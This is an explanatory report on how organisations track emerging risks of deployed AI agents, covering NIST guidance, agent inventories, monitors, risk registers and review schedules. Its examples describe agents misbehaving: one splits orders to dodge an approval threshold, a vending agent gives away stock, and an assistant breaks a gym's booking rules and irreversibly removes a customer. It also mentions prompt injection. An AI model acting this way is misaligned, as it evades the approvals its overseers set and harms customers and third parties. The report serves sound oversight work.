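# Tracking emerging and unanticipated risks of deployed AI agents

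## What has to be tracked, and why agents make it harder

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools that act on other systems, with limited human direction. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, check documents and buy supplies, and some do so on a large scale. According to companies' own figures, collected in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents, and the payments company Stripe each week merges more than 1,300 agent-produced code changes after human review.

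An organisation that deploys an agent usually tests it first and lists the ways it might do harm. That list is never complete, because the people who write it miss some harms, and others arise only after the agent has worked for a while among real customers, colleagues and other software. Tracking means continually looking for such risks while the agent is in use, recording them, and following whether they grow or shrink. Drug regulators and airlines do comparable work on products already in service.

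The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, included tracking emerging and unanticipated risks in its general AI guidance in January 2023, before agents were widely used. Agents make this tracking harder, mostly because they act repeatedly and each action can change the conditions for the next.

### Agents, runs and incidents

Definitions of an agent differ little between authors. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) stress independent action towards complex goals, the use of external tools and only occasional human oversight. The US government's definition includes the same elements. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security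 Agency (CISA). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so "SI agent" in a recent federal document means "AI agent".

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work or service. One company can be both, but many deployers buy an agent whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

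A step is one action an agent takes, such as calling a tool, together with the result it reads back. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that searches supplier catalogues, retrieves contracts, compares quotes, drafts orders and sends them for approval. The agent may order only from approved suppliers, and a person must consent to any purchase above €5,000. If a colleague asks this agent to order forty office chairs, the whole job is one run, and each search, comparison and draft is a step.

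An incident is an event in which an agent's behaviour contributed to actual harm or breached a limit set by the organisation. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or a safeguard. If the purchasing agent tries to order from an unapproved supplier and a software check stops it, that is a near miss. If the order goes out but the supplier happens to be out of stock, that is an incident, because the agent breached a limit even though the company lost nothing. If the agent orders 400 chairs at €10 each from an approved supplier and a warehouse clerk happens to query the order in time, that is also a near miss.

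The federal definition, from NIST, NSA and CISA, is narrower. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that the agent reads, counts as an instruction, so the agencies do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. This definition suits their main readers, who train and evaluate very capable agents and need to know when one acts without instruction. It is less useful to deployers, because a company whose agent pays a forged invoice loses the money whether the agent made a mistake or followed a fraudster's hidden command.

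An incident can also occur without a security failure. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, an account of a NIST workshop report, notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions.

Possible incidents belong in a risk register, a maintained list that gives each risk a cause, a possible harm, an owner, evidence, a response and a review date. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) treats risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, so an entry that names a harm without indicating how often it might happen is incomplete. Many organisations already keep registers for their computer systems. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes how these registers contribute to an enterprise-wide view of risk, and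 entries about agents can be included in the same way.

### Existing, unanticipated and emergent risks

Suppose that before a company deploys the purchasing agent, its staff write down that the agent might order from a supplier outside the approved list. They name an owner for the risk and install a check. This is an existing risk because the organisation has identified and recorded it.

In the second month, a supplier complains because the agent told it a rival's asking price while negotiating by email. Other companies may have had the same problem before, but the risk counts as unanticipated because nobody at this company had recorded it when the agent went live.

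In the third case, which develops more slowly, the agent keeps notes on past orders. Requests above €5,000 wait several days for a manager's approval, while smaller ones go through at once. After some weeks, the agent records that smaller orders arrive sooner and begins to split large purchases into parts of €4,000. This is an emergent risk, one that arises or changes during use. A test of the model on launch day would not have found it, because it resulted from the combination of the threshold, the approval delay and the notes.

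Whether a risk is "existing" or "unanticipated" depends on what the organisation had written down, while "emergent" describes how the risk came about. The order-splitting is therefore emergent, and also unanticipated if nobody foresaw it. A far-sighted purchasing department might have listed it before launch, since people also split orders to dodge thresholds. The distinction matters in practice because the company could have learnt about leaked quotes from other people's experience, but could find out whether its own agent had begun to split orders only by watching that agent at work.

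In AI research, "emergent" also describes abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. Such an ability can create a new risk, as when a deployer switches to a bigger model and the agent can then do something that no safeguard covers. But a risk can also emerge in use without any change to the model, as the order-splitting did.

### What NIST asks organisations to do

NIST's framework sorts risk work into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting and what could go wrong in it, Measure covers assessment, and Manage covers the response. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks each function into short outcome statements, and those under Measure 3 concern tracking risks over time.

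Under Measure 3.1, NIST's central measure here, an organisation should have approaches, personnel and documentation in place to regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks, based on factors such as "intended and actual performance in deployed contexts". NIST does not define the three kinds of risk there. Intended and actual performance can be compared only if somebody has written down the intended performance.

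Hsu and colleagues propose a form for doing so. The deployer states how much the agent does on its own, where it may operate, which actions it may and may not take, and what contains it. Each part of the statement can be tested and found false. If the approval records show people consenting by reflex, the claimed degree of human control is false. If the running system lacks a control listed in the paperwork, the claim about containment is false. The form is still a draft and is meant for financial firms, but it takes little effort to state what an agent should do in terms that evidence could contradict. The evidence about actual performance is post-deployment data, which is everything the organisation gathers once the agent is in use, including logs, usage figures, complaints and incident reports.

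In Measure 3.2, NIST asks organisations to consider how to track risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or that have no metric yet. One example comes from Koch's requirement that the purchasing agent's ranking of suppliers remain fair, explainable and open to challenge. No simple rule can test that before each order, so Koch uses periodic audits, human review and a register of exceptions. These don't produce a clean score, but they leave a record that people can review later. NIST warns that failure to measure a risk implies neither that it is high nor that it is low, so a missing score is not a reason to leave the risk out.

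Under Measure 3.3, users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and the organisation should build what it learns into its evaluation metrics. The people affected by an agent often never chose to use it. A supplier whom the purchasing agent passes over, for example, can complain usefully only if it knows that an agent was involved and where to write. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise recommend a channel for reports from third parties. The link to metrics is easy to neglect. If a supplier complained that its quote had leaked, the company would need to reply and, under Measure 3.3, also start checking how often the agent's outgoing emails contain other firms' prices.

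Tracking needs to lead to a response, and other items in the Core provide for that. Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring the system in production, and Manage 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to a previously unknown risk once somebody has found it.

All of this is voluntary. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions, which it describes as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full. Measure 3.1 does not specify what "regularly" means, how many people the work needs or which methods count. Koch concludes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework of this kind while its agent lacks meaningful controls at runtime.

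The framework is also under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as a note at the start of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) now says. Through the summer of 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described the first version as "being revised", and news coverage up to early December 2026 shows no release of a new one. Measures 3.1 to 3.3 mention none of the three subjects, so the instruction gives no reason to expect the tracking outcomes to disappear, though the revision could go further than the instruction requires. The Playbook will change only after the framework does.

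### Why an assessment at launch goes out of date

NIST warned in 2023 that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real settings, and that some risks are latent and increase as systems adapt. This holds for any AI system, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it matters much more for agents. They read European law as assuming that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility is divided among clear roles. They find these assumptions workable for many conventional systems but brittle for agents. Several separate mechanisms make them brittle, and each gives the people who track risks something different to watch.

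### Small chances of error add up

Assume that every step carries a 0.1% chance of a harmful error and that the steps are independent, so that what happens at one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single step goes well is 0.999. The chance that all *n* steps of a run go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one harmful error is therefore

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

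The chance of harm comes to 4.9% for a run of 50 steps, 18% for 200 steps, and 63% for 1,000 steps. To keep it below 1% for a 200-step run, the developer would have to cut the error rate per step to about one in 20,000.

A small test before launch can easily miss a problem of this size. Twenty trial runs of 50 steps each make 1,000 steps, and at the same error rate, there is a 37% chance that the testers see no harmful error. If they approve the agent and it then performs 1,000 such runs a day, about 49 of them will go wrong daily, even though the agent itself has not changed.

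The assumption of independence is doubtful because real errors tend to cluster. Suppose that one run in a hundred meets a faulty tool, that each step in such a run has a 10% chance of harm, and that all other runs are safe. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of 200-step runs now contain a harmful error, compared with the 18% the formula predicted. Those runs average about twenty errors each. In this case, the formula overestimates how many runs go wrong and underestimates how much harm occurs in each.

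The calculation can also come out far too low if the 0.1% comes from short tests and the agent does worse as a run goes on, because early mistakes mislead it later or because the task outgrows what it can keep track of. Clustering alone can't cause this, because if 0.1% really is the average over all 200 steps, the chance of at least one error can't exceed 200 times 0.1%, or 20%. But if the rate is 0.1% for the first 50 steps and doubles with each further 50, the chance of at least one error over 200 steps is 53%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an error rate from short runs is a poor guide to long ones.

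Some errors are also corrected before they do harm. If an agent rereads its draft order and corrects the quantity, counting the mistake as harmful would overstate the danger.

A tracker must watch both the length of runs and exposure, the amount of use against which the organisation counts incidents. If the typical run grows from 50 steps to 200 because staff give the agent bigger jobs, the risk per job rises even though the agent is no worse at any single step.

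### Harmless steps can form a harmful sequence

Koch observes that an agent's actions may each look harmless but combine to produce an unacceptable result. With the split orders, each €4,000 order from an approved supplier breaks no rule, but three orders for the same furniture total €12,000 that no manager has approved. Similarly, an agent's job may require it to read a confidential contract and later write to an outside firm, and it may include a clause from the contract in that message.

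Checks on single steps are still worth having. Koch cites an experiment called ToolSafe, in which such checks cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average while the agents were under attack and raised the completion of harmless tasks by roughly 10%. Those results come from a test rather than customer use, and Koch's own paper offers an argument and a worked example but no experiment. Still, the gap in these checks follows from how they work, because a rule that examines one order at a time cannot add up three orders.

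Monitoring therefore has to cover the whole run, and sometimes a series of runs, since the three orders may go out on different days. This means keeping running totals of purchases for each supplier and each requester, and a record of what the agent has read before it writes to anyone outside.

### Mistakes persist in memory and files

A language model by itself retains nothing between runs, but many agents do retain information, because the software around the model stores notes, files or summaries of past work and feeds them back in later. One wrong entry can then cause errors in many runs. If the purchasing agent records a supplier's discount as 30% when it is 3%, every later comparison of quotes uses that figure, and each resulting order looks like further evidence that the supplier is cheap. Switching to a better model will not fix the error, because the new model will read the same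 note.

Some designs also let agents learn from their own experience. The agent may save methods that worked, write small tools for reuse or rewrite its standing instructions, and a developer may train the model on records of its past runs. All of these can go wrong if "worked" only means that the task got finished. Splitting an order does make it arrive sooner, so an agent that keeps whatever gets tasks finished will keep that trick as readily as a legitimate improvement, unless something in the record marks it as a breach.

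Two trials by the AI developer Anthropic, which Gardhouse and colleagues recount, show how an agent's conduct can deteriorate over weeks of continuous work. In the first, in 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude was to stock items that employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. At first it did well, identifying a demand for specialty drinks and finding products to meet it. By the end of the month, the business had lost money. Claude had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked. As the trial went on, it also offered to deliver goods in person in a blue blazer and a red tie, and when people told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

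Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results improved substantially in its own offices, but the same system at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Both were experiments with small stakes and cooperative, often mischievous, customers. They show that a month of work can reveal behaviour that did not appear in the first days, and that good results in one office may not carry over to another. It is unclear whether accumulated experience caused the decline, because Anthropic did not run a second Claude with its memory reset each day for comparison. Without one, the effect of experience cannot be separated from the effect of customers learning how to get a discount.

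A deployer can make that comparison by keeping a copy of the agent with its memory as it stood on launch day. At intervals, it gives the copy and the deployed agent the same tasks in a closed test environment, repeating each task several times. If the deployed agent breaks limits more often while the model, tools and instructions are identical, its memory is probably the cause. Between tests, the deployer should track what the agent has stored in memory, when, in which run and on what evidence. Without that history, nobody can find the runs that a bad entry has affected or restore an earlier state.

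### The agent changes its own surroundings

An agent's actions change what it later reads. For example, a purchasing agent sees that paper stock is low and orders more. The stock figure stays low until the delivery arrives, so when the agent checks again before then, it places another order. A test against a fixed set of records would not reveal this fault, because those records do not change when the agent places an order.

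People also change their behavior in response to an agent. In the vending trial, employees found that Claude gave discounts on request, and exploited it. Suppliers who deal with a purchasing agent may likewise discover which phrases influence it. More worryingly, managers who have approved two hundred sound orders may well approve the next without reading it. A safeguard can weaken in this way while every document still describes it as working.

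The agent's own record is not enough, so the organisation also has to monitor the systems and people the agent deals with: stock levels compared with outstanding orders, the share of customers who ask for exceptions, and how long approvers take and how often they refuse. If approval time falls from two minutes to four seconds, the change is worth discussing with the approvers, even if they have approved no bad orders.

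### Models, tools and permissions change

Hsu and colleagues write that an agent's risks shift when its underlying model is updated or when it gets more tools, new credentials or a different environment. An agent can then move out of bounds without anyone at the institution making an explicit decision, they write. Suppose another department connects a payment tool to the software the purchasing agent runs on. The €5,000 check applies only to the ordering tool, so the agent can now move money without any check, and the people who approved the agent in spring may not hear about the change.

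Such changes can be constant. Hsu and colleagues report that one agent service at Stripe connects to more than a thousand skills and tools, and that teams there continuously create and modify their own agents. An annual assessment would describe a version of the system that existed for perhaps a day.

Hsu and colleagues therefore tie their assurance to a particular deployment at a particular time, with its model version, tools, credentials, environment and accountable owner. They separate changes that void the earlier assurance from those that call for partial retesting and those that have no effect. Classifying a change takes judgement, and a model update that the supplier calls "minor" may not be minor for one customer's task. Under any scheme, the tracker needs a dated record of every change, including those the developer makes. Without that record, the tracker may not be able to connect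 a jump in complaints on Tuesday to a model change on Monday.

### Identical instructions give different runs

An agent given the same task twice may take different routes. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, a search can return different results at different times, and a small difference in an early step can change all the steps after it. NIST, NSA and CISA count this nondeterminism among the features that take agents beyond what established security practice covers.

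A successful test is therefore a sample. If an agent completes a task a hundred times without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (at that rate, all hundred runs would succeed about one time in twenty). A single demonstration before a committee provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

The same fact makes it easy to dismiss a failure as a fluke, because the agent may behave correctly when staff rerun the task. A failure that occurs once in five hundred runs will almost always be absent from a single rerun, yet at a thousand runs a day it will happen about twice a day on average. The organisation therefore has to watch the spread of outcomes over many runs of similar tasks. It also has to keep an activity log, the time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, steps, tool results and outputs, because it cannot count on recreating the original run.

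### Agents affect one another

Two agents that an organisation found acceptable when assessed separately may still cause problems when they interact. One agent's output becomes another's input, carrying any error or planted command with it. An agent without access to a system may pass the job to one that has it. Hsu and colleagues want the record of a multi-agent system to show how the agents communicate, what each may delegate and to whom, and how credentials pass between them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise limiting communication between agents to intended channels to prevent unauthorised coordination. One agent's influence on another can also be benign. The second vending trial, which added an agent as chief executive, did better in Anthropic's offices, but the models and tools had also improved, so it is unclear how much the added agent contributed.

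Agents can also fail together without communicating. Hsu and colleagues point out that if a hundred agents draw on the same catalogue of tools, one compromised entry affects them all at once, and assessing each agent separately will not reveal this. Errors cluster here too, this time across a whole fleet, so a month without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than the number of incident-free runs suggests.

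Speed makes both problems worse. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. A person who reads yesterday's logs will find a chain of bad handovers only after it has ended. Some monitors (rules, classifiers, AI models or people that review agents' activity and raise alerts) must therefore be automatic, and these need to cover the messages, shared files and delegated tasks that pass between agents as well as each agent's own steps.

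## Assigning people, listing the agents and setting review dates

Before an organisation can monitor its agents, it has to know which ones it has, who is responsible for each, and when someone will next review them. Most of this work is clerical, and the records quickly go out of date unless someone maintains them.

### The agent inventory

The agent inventory is a maintained list of the agents in use. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance, and nearly all considered such a list the first step. One told them, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex." Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, a governance vendor, but the point hardly depends on their interviews, since nobody can review an agent they don't know about.

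An entry for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of purchasing; a named deputy | Tells others whom to ask |
| Purpose | Buys office goods from approved suppliers | Lets reviewers compare actual use with intended use |
| Model and version | Supplier's model, March version | Helps connect new behaviour to an update |
| Tools | Catalogue search, contract archive (read only), email, ordering | Bounds what the agent can do |
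| Credentials | Its own account and one ordering key | Tells responders what to revoke |
| Memory | Notes on past orders, plus a launch-day copy | Tells investigators where errors may persist |
| Other agents | Takes requests from the facilities agent; feeds the invoice agent | Indicates what a stop would disrupt |
| Means of stopping it | On-call engineer revokes the ordering key; last drill in May | Saves time in an emergency |

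The credentials field needs the most care, because agents often run with the access rights of whoever created them. A governance professional in healthcare told Elsayed and Jones that if a colleague with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, everyone who uses the agent can reach those records too. The entry should state whose rights the agent uses. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) draws on Saul's experience managing a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. He reports that the accounts and keys AI systems create never appear in the lists responders work from. When an attacker steals one of these credentials, the customer can't tell which part of the business depends on it. Saul recommends a human owner for every such credential and a tested procedure for revoking it. He gives no counts, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

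The inventory field for other agents matters because agents can come to depend on one another without anyone noticing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an invented scenario in which a firm checks a procurement agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted agent's name. If the inventory lists each agent's direct contacts, the firm can combine the entries into a map and see which agents are two or three links away from a compromised tool.

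NIST's *Govern*, part of its Playbook, recommends that a specific person or team maintain the inventory and that it cover every system, or at least the high-risk ones. It also suggests keeping retired systems on the list for a set time. An investigator may later need to know what a retired agent was able to do.

### Finding unregistered agents

Staff also build or install agents without telling anyone, usually to get their work done, and each way of finding these agents has limits. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that network monitoring can reveal an encrypted connection to an AI service but not which program opened it, and that it misses models that run on the laptop itself. A list of installed products misses a short script, because a script has no installer. Rules that look for typical agent behaviour, such as holding a connection open while running commands, also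 flag ordinary developer tools.

Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that combines several clues, including which AI services a program contacts, whether it runs commands, and what its settings contain. They tested it on a single workstation with 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs, and repeated the test five times. The detector found every agent in most runs. It flagged none of the look-alikes, which were the same programs talking to non-AI services, while two simple behavioural rules flagged all of them. The test is too small to show buyers which detector is best, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge.

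The detector caught an intermittently running agent in about one of every three scans. It scans hourly, so if each scan independently has a one-in-three chance of catching the agent, the chance that all eight scans in a working day will miss it is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. But the scans probably aren't independent. Scans at half past the hour will always miss an agent that runs for two minutes at ten past, so it is worth varying the minute at which the scans run.

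*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes another method, in which a scheduled program compares the activity traces in an organisation's monitoring services with the registry. When the program finds an unknown source, it creates a provisional entry and assigns an administrator to find an owner and set a risk level. It also records scans that find nothing, so an auditor can tell whether a month without new entries was actually scanned. This method only finds agents that already send traces to the monitoring services. An agent in a supplier's cloud may leave no trace in those services or on any laptop, but it still needs a credential to reach the firm's internal systems. Checking that every issued credential has a known owner may therefore reveal agents that the other methods miss.

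### Who does what

Each agent needs an owner, who knows what it is for, whether anyone still needs it and what has changed. The keeper of the risk register maintains the entries, chases overdue reviews and may well maintain the inventory too. Reviewers read the agents' activity and deal with alerts. After an incident, an investigator works out what happened. Somebody must also have the authority to suspend an agent. In a small firm one person will do several of these jobs, but an owner should not be the only reviewer of their own agent and should not investigate its incidents.

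Suppose the head of purchasing promised the board that the purchasing agent would save €200,000. When the agent starts splitting orders, she has an incentive to call this a minor early problem, and she may sincerely believe it is one. NIST notes that keeping testers independent of developers, and having them report through the risk function or directly to executives, may counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon something that has already cost a lot.

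Leaving the risk rating entirely to independent reviewers has drawbacks. The head of purchasing, for example, knows more about purchasing than anyone in the risk department, and a reviewer who gets the blame for incidents but no credit for savings will tend to be too cautious. So the owner should supply the evidence and propose a rating, a second person who gains nothing from the deployment should agree to it, and a senior manager should settle disputes in writing. Some industries go further and keep development, risk management and audit in separate teams. NIST says this may be impractical for smaller organisations, and suggests they at least have decisions questioned by experts with enough standing to change them.

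Published templates don't always keep these jobs separate. The example matrix in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) makes the AI engineer both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation. If that engineer also built the agent, they would be investigating their own work. The roles for suspension are better divided. The engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and legal staff advise.

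The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to have mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents where necessary. Someone also needs permission to use them whenever the agent is running, including nights and weekends. Stopping an agent can also do damage. Saul has seen customers corrupt other systems by killing an agent halfway through its work, and wants them to decide beforehand who may accept the consequences of each way of stopping it. For the purchasing agent, the mildest option is to revoke the ordering key and let it finish its searches. A sensible rule would let any reviewer on duty do this, but require the owner and the risk manager to act together to switch ordering back on. A needless two-hour pause does little harm compared with a night of bad orders. The balance could be quite different for an agent that monitors patients.

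### Dividing the work with developers and tool suppliers

The developer knows when it changes the model and what its own tests found. It also knows what goes wrong for other customers, if its terms allow it to look. It doesn't know whether the agent got the details of a particular task right, such as the number of chairs to order. The deployer knows the task, the permissions and the complaints, but often cannot see inside the model. A tool supplier sees the calls that reach its tool and knows when it changes the tool, but doesn't know why the agent made a call.

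The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers, including model developers, agent developers and hosts, responsible for model robustness, secure infrastructure and standard safeguards. The customer is responsible for prompts, filtering in its own application, monitoring compliance and detecting incidents. This leaves a gap, because the customer has to detect incidents that may be caused by changes only the provider knows about. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls for clearly defined responsibilities both within the organisation and with outside vendors.

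Contracts between the deployer, the developer and the tool supplier should close this gap. The developer should have to announce model changes in advance, label every version, keep the old version available long enough for testing, and report incidents at other customers that could also happen at the deployer. It should also disclose known limitations and any risks it has left untreated, which NIST's *Manage* recommends reporting to those who acquire a system. The tool supplier should give notice of new functions, security breaches and changes to the tool's description. The description matters because, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The deployer should send the developer enough of the activity log to investigate a fault and tell it about major changes of use. Notice periods for incidents must leave the deployer time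 to meet its own legal reporting deadlines.

Small deployers will rarely get all this, because they must either accept a supplier's standard terms or not use its product. They can still choose a supplier that labels its versions, and run their own tests to detect unannounced changes.

### Fixed dates and triggered reviews

NIST lets organisations decide how often to review their risk management. Reviews on fixed dates are easy to plan and don't depend on anyone noticing a change. They also catch slow developments that have no obvious starting point, such as notes accumulating in an agent's memory or managers approving orders more and more quickly.

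Reviews on fixed dates can catch changes late. If an agent changes at random times, a change goes unreviewed for, on average, half the interval between reviews. With quarterly reviews that is about 45 days, in which an agent with 1,000 runs a day completes 45,000 runs. Reviewers also spend hours on agents that haven't changed, and after finding nothing three times in a row, they may not look hard the fourth time.

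A triggered review follows a change or an incident. The change may be a new model version, tool or permission. It may also be a new user group, which may bring requests nobody tested, as with Anthropic's vending agent at the *Wall Street Journal*. An incident should prompt a review even if it happened elsewhere. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case from ordinary use, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The case gave any firm whose agents make bookings a reason to check them that week.

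Triggers fail when nobody reports the change, or when many changes each seem too small to count. IMDA added advice on change management in its May 2026 version because small changes can have outsized effects in complex systems. Most organisations will need both fixed-date and triggered reviews. It helps if the software that grants a permission also opens the review automatically, and if a set number of minor changes since the last review, say five, counts as a major change. A triggered review should postpone the next fixed-date review only if it covered the whole agent, not just the new tool.

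### An invented example: 40 agents

A hypothetical trading firm finds that it has 40 agents. IMDA suggests judging an agent's risk by the range of its actions, whether people can reverse them, and how much it decides alone. The firm sorts its agents on that basis, using their tools and credentials rather than their stated roles. The meeting scheduler can write to every employee's mailbox, so despite its seemingly harmless role, it goes into the highest-risk group until somebody narrows its access.

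| What the agents can do | Agents | Reviewer | Weekly reading | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, order, or write to outsiders unchecked | 6 | Risk team | 3 hours each | Monthly, 4 hours |
| Change internal records that staff can restore | 14 | Trained colleague from another department | 1 hour each | Quarterly, 3 hours |
| Read, or draft text for a person to check | 20 | Owner, with spot checks by the risk team | 15 minutes each | Yearly, 2 hours |

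Weekly reading takes 18 + 14 + 5 = 37 hours. Full reviews take 288 + 168 + 40 = 496 hours a year, and the firm allows another 180 hours for 60 triggered reviews. Together, the reviews average 13 hours a week, bringing the total to 50 hours, or one and a quarter full-time posts. If the firm budgeted for half a post, it should find out before an incident. One way to reduce the workload is to limit what the agents can do. Taking away the payment tool from one agent in the top group moves it to the middle group, which saves 140 hours a year and prevents the most harmful thing it could have done.

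Even with three hours a week, a reviewer can read only a sample of runs. If half of that time goes to alerts and the other half to randomly chosen runs, at six minutes a run, the reviewer reads 15 random runs a week. A fault that affects one run in a hundred has a 14% chance of appearing among them in any one week and an 86% chance over a quarter, and the reviewer must still recognise it.

### How the arrangement fails

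Such an arrangement decays unless people maintain it. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, simulated healthcare organisations and found 56–63% fewer incidents under their full governance scheme than under none. When adoption stalled, about 80% of the benefit disappeared. They assumed all the probabilities, so the percentages are not measurements, but it is plausible that the benefit depends on sustained effort.

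Agents commonly lose their owners through reorganisations. In the example, the firm merges two departments in April and the owner of the refund agent leaves, but her name stays in the inventory. The agent keeps running and its alerts go to a closed mailbox. Comparing the listed owners with the staff directory each month would reveal this. Sending every owner a test message would also reveal it, and would identify people who are still employed but no longer know that the agent is theirs. If no one claims an agent within a week, the risk manager should suspend it.

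Silent vendor updates are harder to spot, because the inventory still shows the old version and nothing triggers a review. The firm can catch some of them by running the same 50 test tasks every week and counting the failures. Suppose the agent normally fails 2% of the tasks, and the firm investigates whenever it sees four or more failures. It will investigate needlessly in just under 2% of weeks. If an update raises the failure rate to 10%, the firm has a 75% chance of detecting it in the first week. Smaller changes take more tasks or more weeks to detect, and the test will miss any change in behaviour that the tasks don't cover.

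The third failure is having more alerts than reviewers can read. At six minutes each, reviewers can read 185 alerts in half of the firm's 37 weekly hours. If the monitors raise 250, the backlog grows by 65 a week and reaches 845 after a quarter. Reviewers may hide this by closing alerts unread, so the firm should track how long each alert stayed open, how long somebody looked at it, and the age of the oldest open alert. IMDA recommends a similar check on people who approve agents' actions. Raising the alert threshold clears the queue but can discard important alerts, so reviewers should first read a random sample of those it would drop.

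Drills can expose all three problems, as well as a written suspension procedure that doesn't work in practice. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises. One useful exercise is to phone, at an awkward hour, the person with authority to suspend the refund agent, and time how long it takes to stop a test copy.

### How many organisations have such arrangements

Nobody seems to have published an independent survey of how many organisations keep an agent inventory. The available figures come mostly from companies that sell security products or advice, and they measure different things.

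The consultancy Deloitte found in its 2026 survey that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, which it takes to include clear limits on their decisions, real-time monitoring and audit trails. *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a survey by the security vendor Saviynt. Osterman Research surveyed 750 business leaders for *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the software vendor AvePoint commissioned, and found that about 21% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The share that could not tell whether staff used unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026, which may mean that control got worse or that more leaders realised what they didn't know.

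According to Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 91% of organisations in the previous year's survey used agents, but only 10% had a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities, the accounts and keys that software uses. Barely half now have a strategy for managing AI, but that is a much broader question, so the result can't be compared directly with the 10%.

Canale and Soulis cite two further studies from 2025. IBM, itself a security vendor, found that 37% of organisations that had suffered a data breach had policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use. In a global study of 48,000 people, 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. That study asked about AI tools in general, not agents specifically. But if employees are as reluctant to mention their agents, an inventory that relies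 on people to register them will miss many.

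## Keeping a risk register with room for unforeseen risks

The agent inventory lists the agents an organisation uses, and the risk register lists what could go wrong with them. Recording only well-documented risks will leave out those that nobody has met before, but recording every worry will soon make the register too long to read.

### What an entry contains

Each entry gives a risk's cause, possible harm, owner, evidence, response and review date. For agents, four more fields are worth adding: the date of first entry, the agents affected, a warning sign and a history of changes.

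The cause in a register entry has to be specific enough to check. If the entry says "the agent may split an order to avoid the €5,000 approval", a reviewer can look for split orders in the order records, whereas "the AI may behave unexpectedly" gives them nothing to look for. The entry should also say who would be harmed. This is often someone outside the firm, such as a supplier whose price the agent has disclosed, and a firm that counts only its own losses will underrate the risk.

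In the evidence field, the owner records the source of the belief about the risk (the firm's own logs, a test, another company's incident or a colleague's hunch) and its date. A hunch is a fair reason to open an entry, but it should be labeled so that nobody later mistakes it for a test result. The response field describes the safeguard, when someone last checked that it worked, and the risk that remains with it in place. If the firm has accepted that remaining risk, the field also names the manager who made the decision.

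The warning sign is a change that would show the risk is growing, such as several orders from one requester to one supplier within a week. Without one, the owner has nothing to compare at the review date and writes "no change". The list of affected agents links the entry to the inventory, so when a tool changes, the keeper of the register can find every risk that involves it. The date of first entry shows whether the firm knew of a risk before deployment. The history keeps old ratings and the reasons for changing them, so anyone can see who lowered a rating shortly before an audit.

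### Deriving entries from the parts of an agent

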